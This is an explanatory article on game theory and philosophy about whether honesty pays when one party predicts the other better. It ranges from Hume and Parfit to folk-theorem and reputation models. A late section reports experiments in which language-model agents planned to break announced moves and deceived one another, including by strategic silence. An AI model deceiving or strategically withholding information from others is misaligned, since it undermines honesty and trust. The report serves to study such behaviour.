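# Is honesty the best policy in repeated dealings with a more intelligent party?

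## What does it mean for honesty to be the best policy?

The old maxim "honesty is the best policy" means that telling the truth is in the speaker's own interest. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, have a standard argument for it. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, a liar who is caught loses future trust, which is often worth more than what the lie gained. The argument is harder to make when one party can predict the other much better than the other can predict it. The better predictor might know which lies will never be discovered. It might also have no need to lie, because it can already learn what it wants to know from the other's honest answers.

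"Best" here means most profitable over the whole course of the dealings. Whether honesty is a duty is a separate question, because a person can consistently believe that it is a duty and that it leaves the honest party much worse off.

### Hume's sensible knave

The philosopher David Hume separated these questions in the conclusion (Section 9) of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He first explains why people approve of virtue. He then considers our "interested obligation" to it, asking whether people who care about their own happiness do best by practising every moral duty. For most virtues he easily answers yes, since temperance, good manners and kindness benefit whoever has them. Justice is the exception, because Hume concedes that a man "may often seem to be a loser by his integrity".

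Hume's "sensible knave" exploits this. He follows the general rule of honesty, which for Hume covers property and good faith as well as truthful speech, but breaks it when doing so would add a lot to his fortune and do no great damage to society.

Hume admits that anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer may find none convincing, but he offers several. Honest people have peace of mind, and in decent natures the disgust at treachery outweighs any profit. Even a knave who is never caught has traded his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". These reasons concern what is worth wanting, so a person who cares only about profit can dismiss them. One other reply does appeal to profit. Knaves mean to cheat moderately and in secret, but sooner or later they give in to a temptation they can't resist and lose their reputation and all future trust.

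That reply depends on the knave misjudging an occasion or failing to hold back. It loses most of its force against a knave who can work out what the people around him would notice and how they would react, because he could go on taking advantage of the exceptions indefinitely. Hume doesn't claim otherwise, and when he grants that knaves might be "ever so secret and successful", he appeals instead to the value of character.

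### A weekly sale

In a simple example, a seller has a new item each week that costs her 2 to supply. The item is equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 10 to the buyer if good and 0 if bad. Only the seller knows which it is. Each week, the two may or may not agree on a price.

Selling a good item creates a gain of 8 for the two to share, while selling a bad one wastes 2. If the buyer could rely on the seller's word, they would trade only the good items, for an average gain of 4 a week. But at any price above 2, she also makes money by selling a bad item.

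### Not lying, disclosing, not misleading

The obvious requirement for the seller to be honest is that she not call a bad item good. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of a lie, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted one is a statement made by someone who does not believe it, so that somebody else will believe it. This definition does not require the statement to be false, so a seller who wrongly thinks her item is bad and calls it good has lied, even though what she said is true. Honesty in the plain sense means saying only what one believes to be true.

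Honesty in that sense permits silence. Suppose the buyer asks the seller for her *reservation price*, the lowest price she would accept, which is 2. If she says 6, she lies. If she says 2, she discloses private information that the buyer can use to bargain. If she declines to answer, she neither lies nor discloses the price.

Someone who never lies can still earn more by withholding information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows which of two tasks a company should carry out. If she keeps this to herself, the company does best to hire her as a well-paid manager to choose the task, and each side gets a payoff of 3. If she tells, the company hires her for the right task at a lower salary, and she gets 2 while the company gets 5. Disclosure raises the total from 6 to 7 but leaves Sally worse off, so an argument that lying is unprofitable gives her no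 reason to volunteer what she knows.

The remaining requirement is not to mislead. PhilPapers' *lying vs misleading* describes misleading as saying something true from which the hearer infers something false. The seller might say that her last three customers all came back, without adding that they came back to complain. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* also includes, among the ways to deceive without lying, actions that give a false impression and deliberate withholding that leads the other person to a false conclusion. She could wrap a bad item in the paper she normally keeps for good ones. Her silence can mislead too. If she has pointed out every defect for a year, saying nothing about an item today amounts to telling the buyer that it has none.

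Philosophers disagree about what counts as a lie, and PhilPapers notes that some include false implications. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* lists conditions that together are enough to make a statement a lie, one of which is that the speaker assures others, openly or by implication, that it is true. That leaves some doubt about whether bluffs in bargaining are lies, since both sides may take it for granted that "I can't go below 6" carries no such assurance. For profit, the definition of "lie" matters less than which of these acts the other party can detect and which it will punish. A flat false statement about something the buyer can later check is usually the easiest to detect, while a true but misleading remark is much harder.

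### Who is honest to whom, and who is more intelligent

Whether honesty benefits the stronger party and whether it benefits the weaker party are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Here the stronger party is the one that predicts the other better, regardless of wealth or force. The weaker party's lies are unlikely to work, which favors honesty, but its truthful answers may give the stronger party the information it needs to drive a hard bargain. The stronger party may have little fear of being caught if it lies. In the weekly sale, either the buyer or the seller can be the stronger party. A buyer who reads the seller's face perfectly is the stronger party even though only the seller has inspected the item.

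"More intelligent" also needs a definition. The forum writer Habryka observes in *Diagonalization* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of competence for settings with several agents. The phrase can refer to at least three different advantages.

The most extreme is *simulation*, in which one party can predict what the other will do, perhaps by running a copy of its reasoning. This takes little computation, even when predicting how the other will react to being simulated. Game theorists and decision theorists call such a party a predictor. Habryka concedes that perfect prediction with little computation is an idealisation and runs into the limits of what anyone can compute.

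A milder advantage is *deeper modelling*. A party's depth of recursive modelling is the number of layers of "what you think I think" that it can represent, and a party that can manage one more layer than the other can plan around the other's suspicions. For example, when a seller calls something "good", a naive buyer believes him, while a wary buyer asks what the seller wants him to believe. A seller who foresees this wariness may instead say something that a wary buyer will find reassuring.

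The third advantage is *more memory and computing power*. A seller who remembers every past conversation, and can search thousands of possible remarks for the one that works best, can find patterns that the buyer lacks the time to find, even if she understands his mind no better than he understands hers. The forum post *modelling deception* argues in a footnote that if checking whether a message comes from the deceiver's method takes more computation than the target can learn to do with their time and information, they have no chance of learning to tell deceptive messages from honest ones, however often the two parties meet.

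Ordinary cunning is weaker than any of these. In the same post, a child's simple poker tricks work on the family's other players once or twice, but they have usually caught on by the third attempt. The post conjectures that over many rounds, if the target also has outside information, a deceiver can stay ahead only with a working model of the target, because the model can account for what she learns. The argument rests more on intuition than proof, but it suggests why repetition is a reasonable defence against simple tricks and a doubtful one against a deceiver who can predict the target.

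### Repeated games and the price of a lie

Game theorists call one round of dealings, such as one week's sale, a *stage game*, and its repetition a *repeated game*. A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history. For example, a buyer's strategy might be to buy whenever the seller says the item is good, unless she has ever sold him a bad one that she called good. Because strategies can depend on the past, each party has to consider how the other will respond to what it does now.

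How much that response matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a gain of 1 next period and lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 every period, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. With δ = 0.5, the same stream is worth only 2. Patient parties have a δ close to 1, so they have the most to lose from a spoiled relationship.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be unfair or inefficient. It differs from *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a course of action in a way the other party believes. For example, a seller makes a commitment if she deposits money with a third party, to go to the buyer if the item turns out to be bad. Only promising a refund isn't a commitment, because whether she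 pays it will depend on what she finds profitable at the time.

### Cheap talk

Most of what the seller can say carries no commitment. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines *cheap talk* as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but people act on it, and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistakes has a reason to be truthful. Farrell and Rabin think the common reaction that nobody should believe cheap talk confuses having no direct effect with having no effect.

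They show this with Sally again, now applying to a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one and doesn't know her ability. Suppose that an able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. Either way she wants the company to know her ability, so it can believe what she says. But if a less able Sally would also get 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors the work, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the company would learn nothing from the claim.

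Between these extremes, people can communicate some of the truth. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Farrell and Rabin retell, Sally has ability *t* and would most like the company to believe that it is slightly higher, at *t* + *b*. She can't credibly report her exact ability, because if the company subtracts an amount *c* for exaggeration, she adds *c* to her claim. But she can be credible if only a few broad claims have any effect. The next claim up may then land her in a job she can't handle, so she makes the accurate one. The larger *b* is, the vaguer her claims have to be.

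A single week's sale resembles the case in which Sally's claim is worthless, because the seller would like the buyer to think the item is good whatever its quality. Even where interests coincide, truthful talk is never the only equilibrium. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker therefore has no reason to make sense. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd for parties who share a language and have no motive to lie. That seems right, but their reason comes from how people use words, not from the definition of equilibrium. They add that people lie less than the theory suggests.

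### What the folk theorem allows

Repeated dealings can make the seller's word credible when it would not be in a single sale. The general result behind this is the *folk theorem*, which describes the payoffs that patient players can sustain in equilibrium when they play a game repeatedly. The standard modern treatment is *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986).

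A player's *minimax value* is the payoff the player gets when the others do their worst and the player responds as well as possible. In the weekly sale it is 0 for both players, since either can refuse to trade. The theorem covers every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each of them more than their minimax value. According to the theorem, for any such combination, if the players discount the future little enough, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly those averages.

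The proof is short. Everyone plays the part that produces the chosen payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax value for ever after. Set the minimax value at 0, and let *v* be what a player earns each period by conforming and *d* the most that the player could earn in one period by deviating. Conforming is worth *v*/(1 − δ) and deviating is worth *d* at most, so the player conforms whenever

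*v*/(1 − δ) ≥ *d*.

For any positive *v*, a δ close enough to 1 satisfies this. Punishing forever may also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat hard to believe. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem for two players by limiting the length of the punishment, after which both players return to the original arrangement. If either player fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again.

A small change in patience can change which outcomes are possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin find that in one version of the repeated game, constant defection is the only equilibrium when the players' patience, δ, is below 1/2. At 1/2, cooperating until someone defects also becomes an equilibrium. A known final round changes the result too. Players have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so they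 defect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. However, a small doubt about what kind of player one faces can restore cooperation.

The folk theorem gives the maxim about honesty some support, but rather weak support, because it shows that honest dealing can be stable without providing a way to choose among the stable outcomes. Suppose the buyer learns the quality of each item after buying it, so he can punish the seller for falsely calling it good. Sufficiently patient parties can then sustain honest reports at a price of 9, which gives the seller most of the gain, or at a price of 3, which gives most of it to the buyer. They can also sustain a dishonest arrangement in which the seller calls every item good and the buyer ignores her reports and buys everything at a price of 4. On average, she earns 2 a week and he earns 1. Their total of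 3 is less than the 4 they would get from honest dealing, but each does better than by walking away.

It also doesn't account for differences in intelligence. In an equilibrium, each party's strategy is already a best reply to the other's actual strategy, as if both had predicted correctly. The simple proof also assumes that each party can see what the other has done, but a buyer who never finds out that an item was bad can't punish the seller for it.

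## When does honesty pay in repeated dealings?

Whether the seller in the weekly sale should be honest depends on how much she values future trade and how likely a lie is to end it. Suppose the price is 6. Each sale then earns her 4, and since half of her items are good, an honest seller earns 2 a week on average. The buyer gains 4 from each good item and loses 6 on each bad one. Suppose also that he learns after each purchase whether the item was good, and that if she sells him a bad item as good, he never buys from her again.

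### How patient the seller must be

When her item is bad, a lie earns her 4 this week and nothing afterwards. Honesty earns her nothing this week and an average of 2 in every later week, which is worth 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as lying when

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which holds when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 18, and she would be foolish to give it up for 4. At δ = 0.5 it is worth only 2, so she lies.

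δ depends on the chance that the dealings will continue as well as on the seller's patience. Few people value next week's money at only two thirds of this week's, but if each week has a one in three chance of being the last, even a seller who doesn't mind waiting has a δ of 2/3. A trader who sells to passing tourists therefore has less reason to be honest than a village shopkeeper, however patient they both are.

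The buyer may also fail to discover a lie. Let *q* be the probability that he discovers it. If he doesn't, trade goes on as before, so a lie costs her only *q* times the value of future trade, and honesty pays when

*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.

With δ = 0.9, this requires a *q* of at least 4/18, or about 0.22. Checking a single lie is enough, because an undiscovered lie leaves her in the same position as before. If she doesn't gain overall from one lie, she won't gain from a series of them.

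| Discount factor δ | Value today of future honest trade | Lowest *q* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.02 |

Honesty therefore pays the seller more when the buyer is better at catching lies. With δ = 0.9 again, if the buyer catches half of all lies, each lie costs her 9 on average, so she is honest. If he catches one in ten, a lie costs her 1.8, so she calls every item good and earns 4 a week until he catches her. Counting from the first week, that is worth about 27.6 today, compared with 20 for honest trade.

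But the seller gains from fooling the buyer only while he overestimates his ability to catch her lies. If he knows that he catches only one in ten, he expects her to call everything good, so an item is worth 5 to him on average. He won't pay 6 for it, so she loses the 20 that honest trade would have brought and would prefer him to be harder to fool.

Using one figure for *q* also ignores a seller's ability to predict which lies the buyer will catch. Suppose that half of all bad items have a defect that the buyer always traces to her, and the other half have one that he always blames on himself. A seller who can't tell which defects he will trace to her faces a *q* of 1/2 and stays honest at δ = 0.9. A seller who can tell is honest about those defects and lies about the others. She sells in three weeks out of four, earns 3 a week instead of 2, and never loses his trust. His own gain falls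 from 2 a week to 0.5, but he would get nothing by walking away, so he does better to keep buying even if he suspects what she is doing. She resembles Hume's sensible knave, who cheats only when it is safe, though Hume doubted that knaves would have the judgment to do this.

### When the stakes vary

The calculation so far assumes that the stakes are the same every week. Suppose one week a rich customer's order would let the seller make 30 on a bad item. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth only 18, so she lies even if she is certain to lose the buyer. In general, she lies whenever the gain exceeds 18 times the probability of discovery.

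In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed how someone decides whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. Because only conduct can show that a person is reliable, friends and enemies both benefit from building a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile, and then exploits that reputation. A long record of honesty in small matters is therefore weak evidence about large ones, because an enemy and a friend would both have produced it.

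Who sets the stakes therefore matters. Atakan et al. (2020) study repeated advice in which one party chooses them. For example, an investor might decide how much to save before hearing a financial adviser's recommendation, or the adviser might control which investments are on offer. An adviser who sets the stakes can create an opportunity to betray the investor, but if the investor sets them, he can try to keep the adviser's gain from any one betrayal smaller than the value of continuing to advise him.

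### A reputation for keeping one's word

The buyer in the weekly sale starts out trusting the seller, but more often people are unsure at first whom they are dealing with. Game theorists model this by giving a party a *type*, such as "never lies", which it knows and others have to infer. A party's *reputation* is what others believe about its type or future conduct, given its record.

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) ask how much such a reputation is worth. One of their examples is the investment bank First Boston, which lost many key staff to Merrill Lynch in the early 1990s after Archibald Cox Jr broke a promise of high bonuses. In their model, a firm serves a new customer each period. The firm first learns whether good work will be cheap or expensive this time, then announces what quality it will deliver. The customer then decides whether to trust the firm,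 while the firm decides what to deliver. Later customers learn whether the firm kept its word.

The firm is either honest or opportunistic. An honest firm chooses its announcements for profit but always does what it announced. An opportunistic firm has the same costs but can break its word whenever it likes.

In the worked example, a customer who trusts the firm gains 2 from good work and loses 2 from bad work. The firm gains 2 from doing bad work for a trusting customer. From good work, it gains 1 when the work is cheap to do and loses 1 when it is expensive. If customers always believed the firm, an honest firm would do best to promise good work when it is cheap and admit that the work will be bad when it is expensive. After such an admission, the customer stays away and both get 0. If good work is cheap 80% of the time, the firm earns 0.8 on average. This is its *Stackelberg payoff*, the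 most a party could earn if it could commit itself first and the other party then chose its best reply.

A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for good work. An honest firm can announce that it won't do good work in an expensive period and still keep its reputation. A firm that can't make announcements, and that customers stop trusting once it does bad work, has to do good work at a loss in those periods. In one equilibrium, it therefore earns only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

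Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm of either type earns at least close to its Stackelberg payoff in *every* equilibrium, given two conditions. Later customers must get some evidence of whether the firm kept its word, and each quality must occasionally be the only one the firm can deliver. A contractor who is ill, for instance, can't do good work that day, and a factory facing an inspection has to do good work. If each quality is the only option 1% of the time in the example, a patient firm is guaranteed at least 0.778.

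The proof limits the number of periods in which customers disbelieve the firm. A customer who doubts a promise of good work must think it fairly likely that the firm is opportunistic and about to break the promise. If the firm then keeps it, later customers become more confident that the firm is honest. Their confidence can't rise above certainty, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The expected number is at most −log π₀ divided by a constant, where π₀ is the probability customers initially assign to the firm being honest. Lowering π₀ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this limit. A fixed number of bad periods hardly matters to a firm that is patient enough.

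Without the condition about illness and inspections, a promise can itself look suspicious. Suppose the firm can always deliver either quality, and customers think only an opportunist would promise good work. An honest firm then gains nothing by promising it, so it announces bad work, does bad work and has no customers. Nobody ever makes the promise that would prove the customers wrong, so they keep their belief, and the firm earns 0 forever without telling a lie. If good work is sometimes the only possible kind, an honest firm must sometimes promise it, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of dishonesty.

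Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to a seller who announces the quality of her goods, and the weekly sale fits this version if she meets a new buyer each week. Chance decides whether her item is good, so even an honest seller regularly says "good". If later buyers can tell whether her earlier claims were true, and think there is some chance, however small, that she is someone who never lies, then a patient seller earns at least about 2 a week in every equilibrium. The folk theorem, by contrast, allows equilibria in which she earns almost nothing. If her effort alone determined the quality, equilibria with no trade would be possible again.

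This strongly supports the view that a reputation for honesty is useful, but it supports being honest less strongly. The opportunistic firm does at least as well as the honest one, because it can always copy the honest firm and stop when lying is more profitable.

### Lying with a mixed record

Fudenberg and colleagues find a minimum that a patient firm can rely on earning. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, looks for the maximum, and finds that an adviser can earn more than by being honest, even though everyone eventually learns of every lie.

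In Pei's model, an adviser meets a new client each period. An investment is good with probability *p*, which is less than 1/2, and only the adviser knows whether it is good. He recommends it or advises against it. A client who invests gains 1 if the investment is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so she wouldn't invest without advice. The adviser gets 1 whenever she invests, but guilt lowers his payoff by *c* each time he makes a false statement. Clients can see all past recommendations and how each investment turned out. They know that *c* is below 1 but not its exact value. Because it is below 1, any adviser would rather lie to a trusting client than tell her the truth about a bad investment.

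An adviser who always tells the truth, and whom clients believe, earns *p* per period on average. If clients knew the adviser's *c*, he could never do better than that, however patient he was. When they don't know it, the highest average that a very patient adviser can reach in any equilibrium is approximately

*p* × [1 + (*c*₁ − *c*) / (2*p* + *c*₁(1 − 2*p*))],

where *c*₁ is the highest cost of lying that clients consider possible.

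If *p* is 0.3, an adviser with no conscience (*c* = 0) can earn up to 0.56 when clients think his cost might be 0.8, compared with 0.3 for complete honesty. As *c*₁ approaches 1, his maximum approaches 0.6, which is what he could earn by committing in advance to a rule for when to recommend a bad investment. Economists call this arrangement Bayesian persuasion. The formula doesn't include the *probability* that an adviser is highly scrupulous, so if he is patient enough, a small chance that he has strong scruples helps him as much as a large one.

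Only the most scrupulous type gains nothing, because his maximum is *p*. He has nobody better to be mistaken for.

A patient adviser has to lie very many times for lying to raise his long-run average, and each lie reveals something about him. If the most scrupulous type never lied, the first lie would show that the adviser wasn't that type, and he could earn much less from then on. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, the most scrupulous type does lie now and then, though less often than the other types. One lie therefore doesn't expose an adviser with no conscience, and he can rebuild his reputation by telling the truth for a while before he lies again.

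Pei also considers advisers whose conscience outweighs any gain from lying. Unscrupulous advisers can be worse off when clients believe such people exist. Moderately ethical advisers can then gain by imitating the most scrupulous ones, which limits how often they lie. The unscrupulous advisers were relying on those occasional lies for cover, so they have to lie less too.

In both Pei's model and the first version of the weekly sale, others discover every lie. Patience makes the seller honest because the buyer leaves for ever after one lie. It lets Pei's adviser profit from lying because each client deals with the adviser once and considers only whether the current recommendation is more likely to be right than wrong. The folk theorem also allows reactions other than leaving for ever. For honesty to pay, people have to discover a lie and punish it severely enough.

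### Catching lies by counting

These arguments all require somebody to find out whether a statement was true, so they don't apply to the seller who lies only about defects that the buyer will never notice. However, she calls about 75 of every hundred items good, and the buyer knows that only about 50 are. An honest seller would rarely call more than 60 good. By counting her claims, he can be almost certain that she is lying, even though he can't identify a single lie.

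Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this observation into a general method. In one of their examples, two people vote between two options. Each may care a little or a lot about the result, and when they disagree, the one who cares more ought to win. In a single vote, both would claim to care a lot. But if there are two votes and each person may claim this only once, each will save the claim for the vote that matters more to them. With many votes, each person has to report each strength of preference about as often as it naturally occurs. The method also works for haggling over a price, where each side has a quota for every valuation it might claim.

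As the number of linked decisions grows, it becomes an equilibrium for everyone to be as truthful as the quota permits, and the share of decisions on which the quota forces them to lie shrinks towards zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, found that one of the original paper's bounds on lying was too tight, but this conclusion still holds after the correction. Someone who is as truthful as possible also gets close to the intended average payoff, whatever the others do.

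The method works only if the rule for turning reports into decisions is efficient, meaning no other rule would make somebody better off on average without making anybody worse off. People then have no reason to swap their reports between two decisions, because the rule already gives them their way on the decisions they care about most. Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that everyone knows how often each preference occurs, that preferences are independent from one decision to the next, and that each person's preferences depend only on that person's own information.

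### A quota for the seller

Now suppose the buyer never learns the quality of anything he buys. Without a quota, the seller would call all 100 items over 100 weeks good, so the buyer wouldn't buy any. They therefore agree that she may call at most 50 of them good and that he will buy only those. Without discounting, she can earn at most 50 × 4 = 200.

The quota won't exactly match the number of good items, which averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If she has more than 50, some go unsold, and if she has fewer, she uses her spare claims on bad items. Each of these affects about two items per hundred weeks on average. If she otherwise tells the truth, he gets about 48 good items and two bad ones, for a gain of 48 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 180, or 1.8 a week. This is not far below the 2 a week from a perfectly honest seller.

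The quota limits how often the seller can lie, but it leaves her indifferent about which items to lie about. A bad item sold as good earns her 4, the same as a good one, so she makes 200 whichever 50 weeks she chooses. Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that what the buyer wants doesn't depend on what the seller knows, which isn't true of this sale. They note that in such cases a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists, but there may be others that are far from truthful.

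With a quota, a small reason to prefer selling good items would be enough to make honesty pay. Suppose that her supplier takes back unsold bad items and pays her 1 for each. Without a quota, she would still lie, because the 4 she gets from a sale is more than 1. With a quota, each claim she uses on a bad item is one she can't use on a good item later. She makes one sale either way, but if she lies, she loses the supplier's payment.

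*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) shows that two parties can sustain such an arrangement without a contract. The receiver checks whether each report occurs as often as it should and ignores the reports if it doesn't, much as an editor eventually ignores a referee who praises everything. Nearly truthful reporting is possible in equilibrium if the players are patient enough and two conditions hold. The sender must do at least as well by telling the truth as by any other way of reporting that produces the same frequencies, and the receiver must do at least as well as by ignoring the reports.

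Discounting creates a further difficulty, because the seller would rather use her claims early. With δ = 0.9 and a quota of 50 in 100 weeks, she would call roughly the first 50 items good whatever their quality, because a claim that she saves for the final weeks is worth almost nothing today. A shorter period removes the temptation. Suppose that she may make one claim every two weeks, and that her first item is bad. If she lies, she gets 4 now and, on average, 0.5 next week from the supplier. If she tells the truth, she gets 1 from the supplier now and 4 next week, when she will sell whatever she has. Honesty pays when

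1 + 4δ ≥ 4 + 0.5δ,

that is, when δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. But the item in the second week no longer has to be good for her to sell it, and the buyer's average gain falls to 0.75 a week. Renault and colleagues begin with a two-stage scheme like this one. They then use long blocks of periods, which make the reports more accurate, and require enough patience that timing within a block hardly matters.

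The buyer also has to keep buying, even when he suspects that the seller is only using up a spare claim. If he stops, they fall back on the babbling equilibrium, in which she tells him nothing useful and he is worse off.

Truthful reporting can be the sender's best response to the counting test and still leave him worse off than if he had been ignored. In an example adapted from Renault and colleagues, a referee advises an editor on projects that are equally likely to be good or bad. With no information, the editor would approve them all. The referee gets 2 from each approval, 1 from the rejection of a good project and, say, 1.5 from the rejection of a bad one. If the editor insists on rejecting half of the projects, the referee does best by truthfully saying which ones are bad. This gives him an average of 1.75, compared with the 2 he would get from an editor who ignored him.

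A counting test also works unusually well against a well-informed party. Renault and colleagues find that, under an additional assumption about how the situation changes over time, very patient players can reach the same payoffs whether or not the sender knows some or all of the future in advance. The seller can still make only the same number of claims, no matter how many weeks ahead she knows which items will be good.

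But a seller who knows the true frequency of good items better than the buyer does can still take advantage of him. If only 30% of the items are good and he believes that half are, she can sell him 20 bad items per hundred weeks without exceeding the quota. He gains 30 × 4 on the good items and loses 20 × 6 on the bad ones, which leaves him with no profit. She could lower the share of good items herself by quietly buying cheaper stock.

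### Language models that announce their moves

Language models are convenient subjects for studying how players actually behave in repeated games, because a researcher can ask them for a private plan before each public statement. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Newer models have since replaced all three.

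Five agents, each run by a language model, played one of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would say. The agents then announced their moves in turn and chose their actual moves, which could differ from what they had announced. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted each of the others. They could read these ratings when planning the next round. The researchers ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times. They counted a broken announcement as planned if the agent's private plan had already named a different move from the one it announced.

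In single-model groups, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another. Llama ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Claude broke 61.9% in one game and none in another, over 1,000 decisions. Where the rates were highest, over 90% of the breaks were planned. An exception was the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its breaks in that game, and most of the others looked like changes of mind.

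A broken announcement isn't necessarily a lie told for profit. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. A diner who alone orders an expensive meal gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. Each diner earns more by ordering an expensive meal, whatever the others order. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying "expensive" and ordering cheap, and earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many, but they all ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each.

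Repetition made some groups more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents all broke their word in the first round, 6% did so in the second, and between 12% and 28% did so after that. GPT-5.2 and Claude also became much more honest in a game about contributing to a shared fund. But GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma it broke more as the rounds went on. All the agents saw every broken announcement, so *q* was 1 throughout. But they couldn't leave the game, and a diner who expects the others to order expensive meals loses nothing more when they stop believing him. In the weekly sale, a lie can lose the seller future sales because the buyer is free to leave.

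Llama agents did badly in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while each of the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, against their 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When the others announced cheap meals, Llama ordered a cheap one and they ordered expensive ones. Llama earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing all the announcements, averaging 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

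Seeing the others break their word for ten rounds didn't protect Llama, which counts against the hope that repetition alone will teach a trusting party to be careful. But it is poor evidence that better prediction wins, because GPT-5.2 and Claude didn't need to predict anything. The expensive meal gives a higher payoff whatever the others order. The gaps were also much smaller in games where following another player's announcement doesn't directly benefit that player.

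When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, every agent earned exactly 2. In the first round, about 90% of them announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced expensive meals, so they were honest about refusing to cooperate. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, but their earnings stayed the same.

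The instructions may partly explain the high rates of planned deception. Shi and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own outcome, and asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that their rates aren't estimates of deception in everyday use.

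In a follow-up, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents run by GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation. The agents could talk freely, and their instructions didn't mention deception or strategy. They still deceived one another, and those with fully shared goals did so in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitors. *The Structure of Deception* (2026), Shi's thesis on both experiments, reports that the planned deception in this freer setting took the form of strategic silence. The agents withheld what they knew, and checking whether each message is true can't detect that.

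## Does being predictable make honesty pay?

In the repeated sale, the buyer punishes a lie after he discovers it, but if he can read the seller's face, he can refuse to buy as soon as she lies. Suppose the two meet only once, at a price of 6, and he spots nine lies in ten without ever mistaking the truth for a lie. He buys whenever she calls the item good and he sees no sign of a lie. On average, he gains 2 from the good items and loses 0.3 on the bad ones he fails to detect, while she earns 2.2. If he couldn't read her at all, he would refuse to buy at that price and she would earn nothing, so she benefits from his ability to detect her lies.

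She still has no reason to be honest. When her item is bad, the truth earns her nothing, while a lie earns her 4 one time in ten and otherwise earns nothing. Honesty can earn more than lying in a single meeting only if the buyer can tell whether she is an honest person and refuses to deal with her if she isn't.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case of this kind. A man's car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He is *transparent*, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always betrays a lie. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this, and she can tell he is lying, so she leaves him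 in the desert. She would have driven him home if he had been disposed to keep his promises even at a loss.

Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. The man knows that he will have no reason to pay once he is home, so he would have to become a different sort of person before he made the promise.

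Telling the truth isn't enough to help him, because if he truthfully said "I won't pay you", the stranger would still drive off. He needs to be someone who will keep the promise, so that he can make it honestly. The case therefore supports keeping one's word more directly than it supports telling the truth.

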